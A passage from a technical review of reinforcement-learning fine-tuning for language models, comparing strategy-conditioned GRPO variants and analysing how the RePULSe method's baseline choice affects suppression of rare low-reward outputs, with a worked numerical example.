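| Model | Version | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment (λ = 0.3) | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Contrast (λ = −0.3) | +1.0 | +3.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | Alignment (λ = 0.3) | −0.2 | +1.4 |
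| Olmo3-7B | Contrast (λ = −0.3) | +0.2 | +2.6 |

Ordinary GRPO without strategies was a stronger competitor to Contrast than the λ = 0 version was. With Qwen, Contrast beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.7 points on the 16-attempt measure, but with Olmo it scored about 2 points lower on single attempts.

Zhou and colleagues explain Contrast's gains by saying it steers the policy towards better strategies. The baseline identity makes this doubtful. They don't train the choice of strategy, and each solution follows a strategy already in its prompt. If the update treats that strategy as part of the prompt, the strategy's mean reward is a legitimate baseline. With fresh samples and no standardisation, either sign of λ then leaves the direction of the expected gradient unchanged, and λ = ±0.3 changes its length by only about 3 percent. Any real difference must come from noise, standardisation,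 clipping or stale samples. Their runs had all four, and the samples became stale because each batch was split into smaller ones for several updates.

Attaching each offset to the wrong strategy made both versions worse than λ = 0 on all four benchmarks, which suggests that the offsets affect training. But Alignment did worse at λ = 0.5 than at 0.3 or 0.7. Variation between training runs could explain this odd pattern, but the tables don't report that variation. The rewards again came from checking answers, where a strategy's mean reward is a fair guide to its quality. If a reward model overrated one style of answer, Contrast would give that style extra credit, at least in individual updates.

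### Samples chosen because they are bad

So far, the sampling policy has been an older version of the one in training, so imitating it did little harm. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) deliberately sample bad outputs, because an improving model produces its worst outputs so rarely that ordinary training almost never suppresses them. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second model, the proposal, to find low-scoring outputs that the policy might still produce. It then lowers the policy's probability of these outputs, alongside ordinary leave-one-out training on the policy's own samples.

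A mean baseline would be dangerous with samples like these. Suppose a policy writes ordinary replies 98 percent of the time, insults 1 percent and threats 1 percent, with rewards of 3, −4 and −8. The proposal produces insults and threats in equal numbers, so the mean reward of its samples is −6. Insults then get an advantage of +2 and threats −2. If each kind of output has its own logit, the average update with a step of size 1 raises the logit of insults by 1, lowers that of threats by 1 and leaves that of ordinary replies unchanged. If the proposal stays fixed, about five steps would make insults as common as ordinary replies.

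Raising the baseline fixes this. With a baseline of 0, both kinds of bad output have negative advantages, and the average changes are −1.94 for insults, −3.94 for threats and +5.88 for ordinary replies. These changes differ from those under the mean baseline by exactly −6 times the imitation term. Arnal and colleagues' lowered baseline keeps a policy close to samples that are mostly acceptable, but here the policy should avoid every sample, so the baseline has to be high enough to push the policy away.

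RePULSe avoids the problem by giving every sample in this part of the loss the same negative weight, whatever its reward. A very high baseline has the same effect after rescaling, because differences in reward then hardly matter. Zhao and colleagues also compare their approach to an earlier method that sets the baseline at the reward threshold below which an output counts as one of the worst. No selected output scores above that threshold, so none gets a positive advantage.

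Zhao and colleagues first tested RePULSe on a small model that completed one prompt with two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of a list of offensive words. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe pushed it much lower at nearly the same average reward. On models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the frequency of very bad outputs, even though the policy received half as many updates. The tests used a relatively strong KL penalty, and they expect the advantage to depend on training the policy close to convergence.

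Unlike the others in this section, these experiments used learned reward models. But except in the test with the word list, they used the same reward model to classify outputs as bad, so the results can't show the effects of its errors. The method would do nothing about a flattering answer that the reward model scores too high, because the proposal targets only low-scoring outputs. If the reward model gives a good answer a low enough score, the proposal will generate that answer and training will suppress it.
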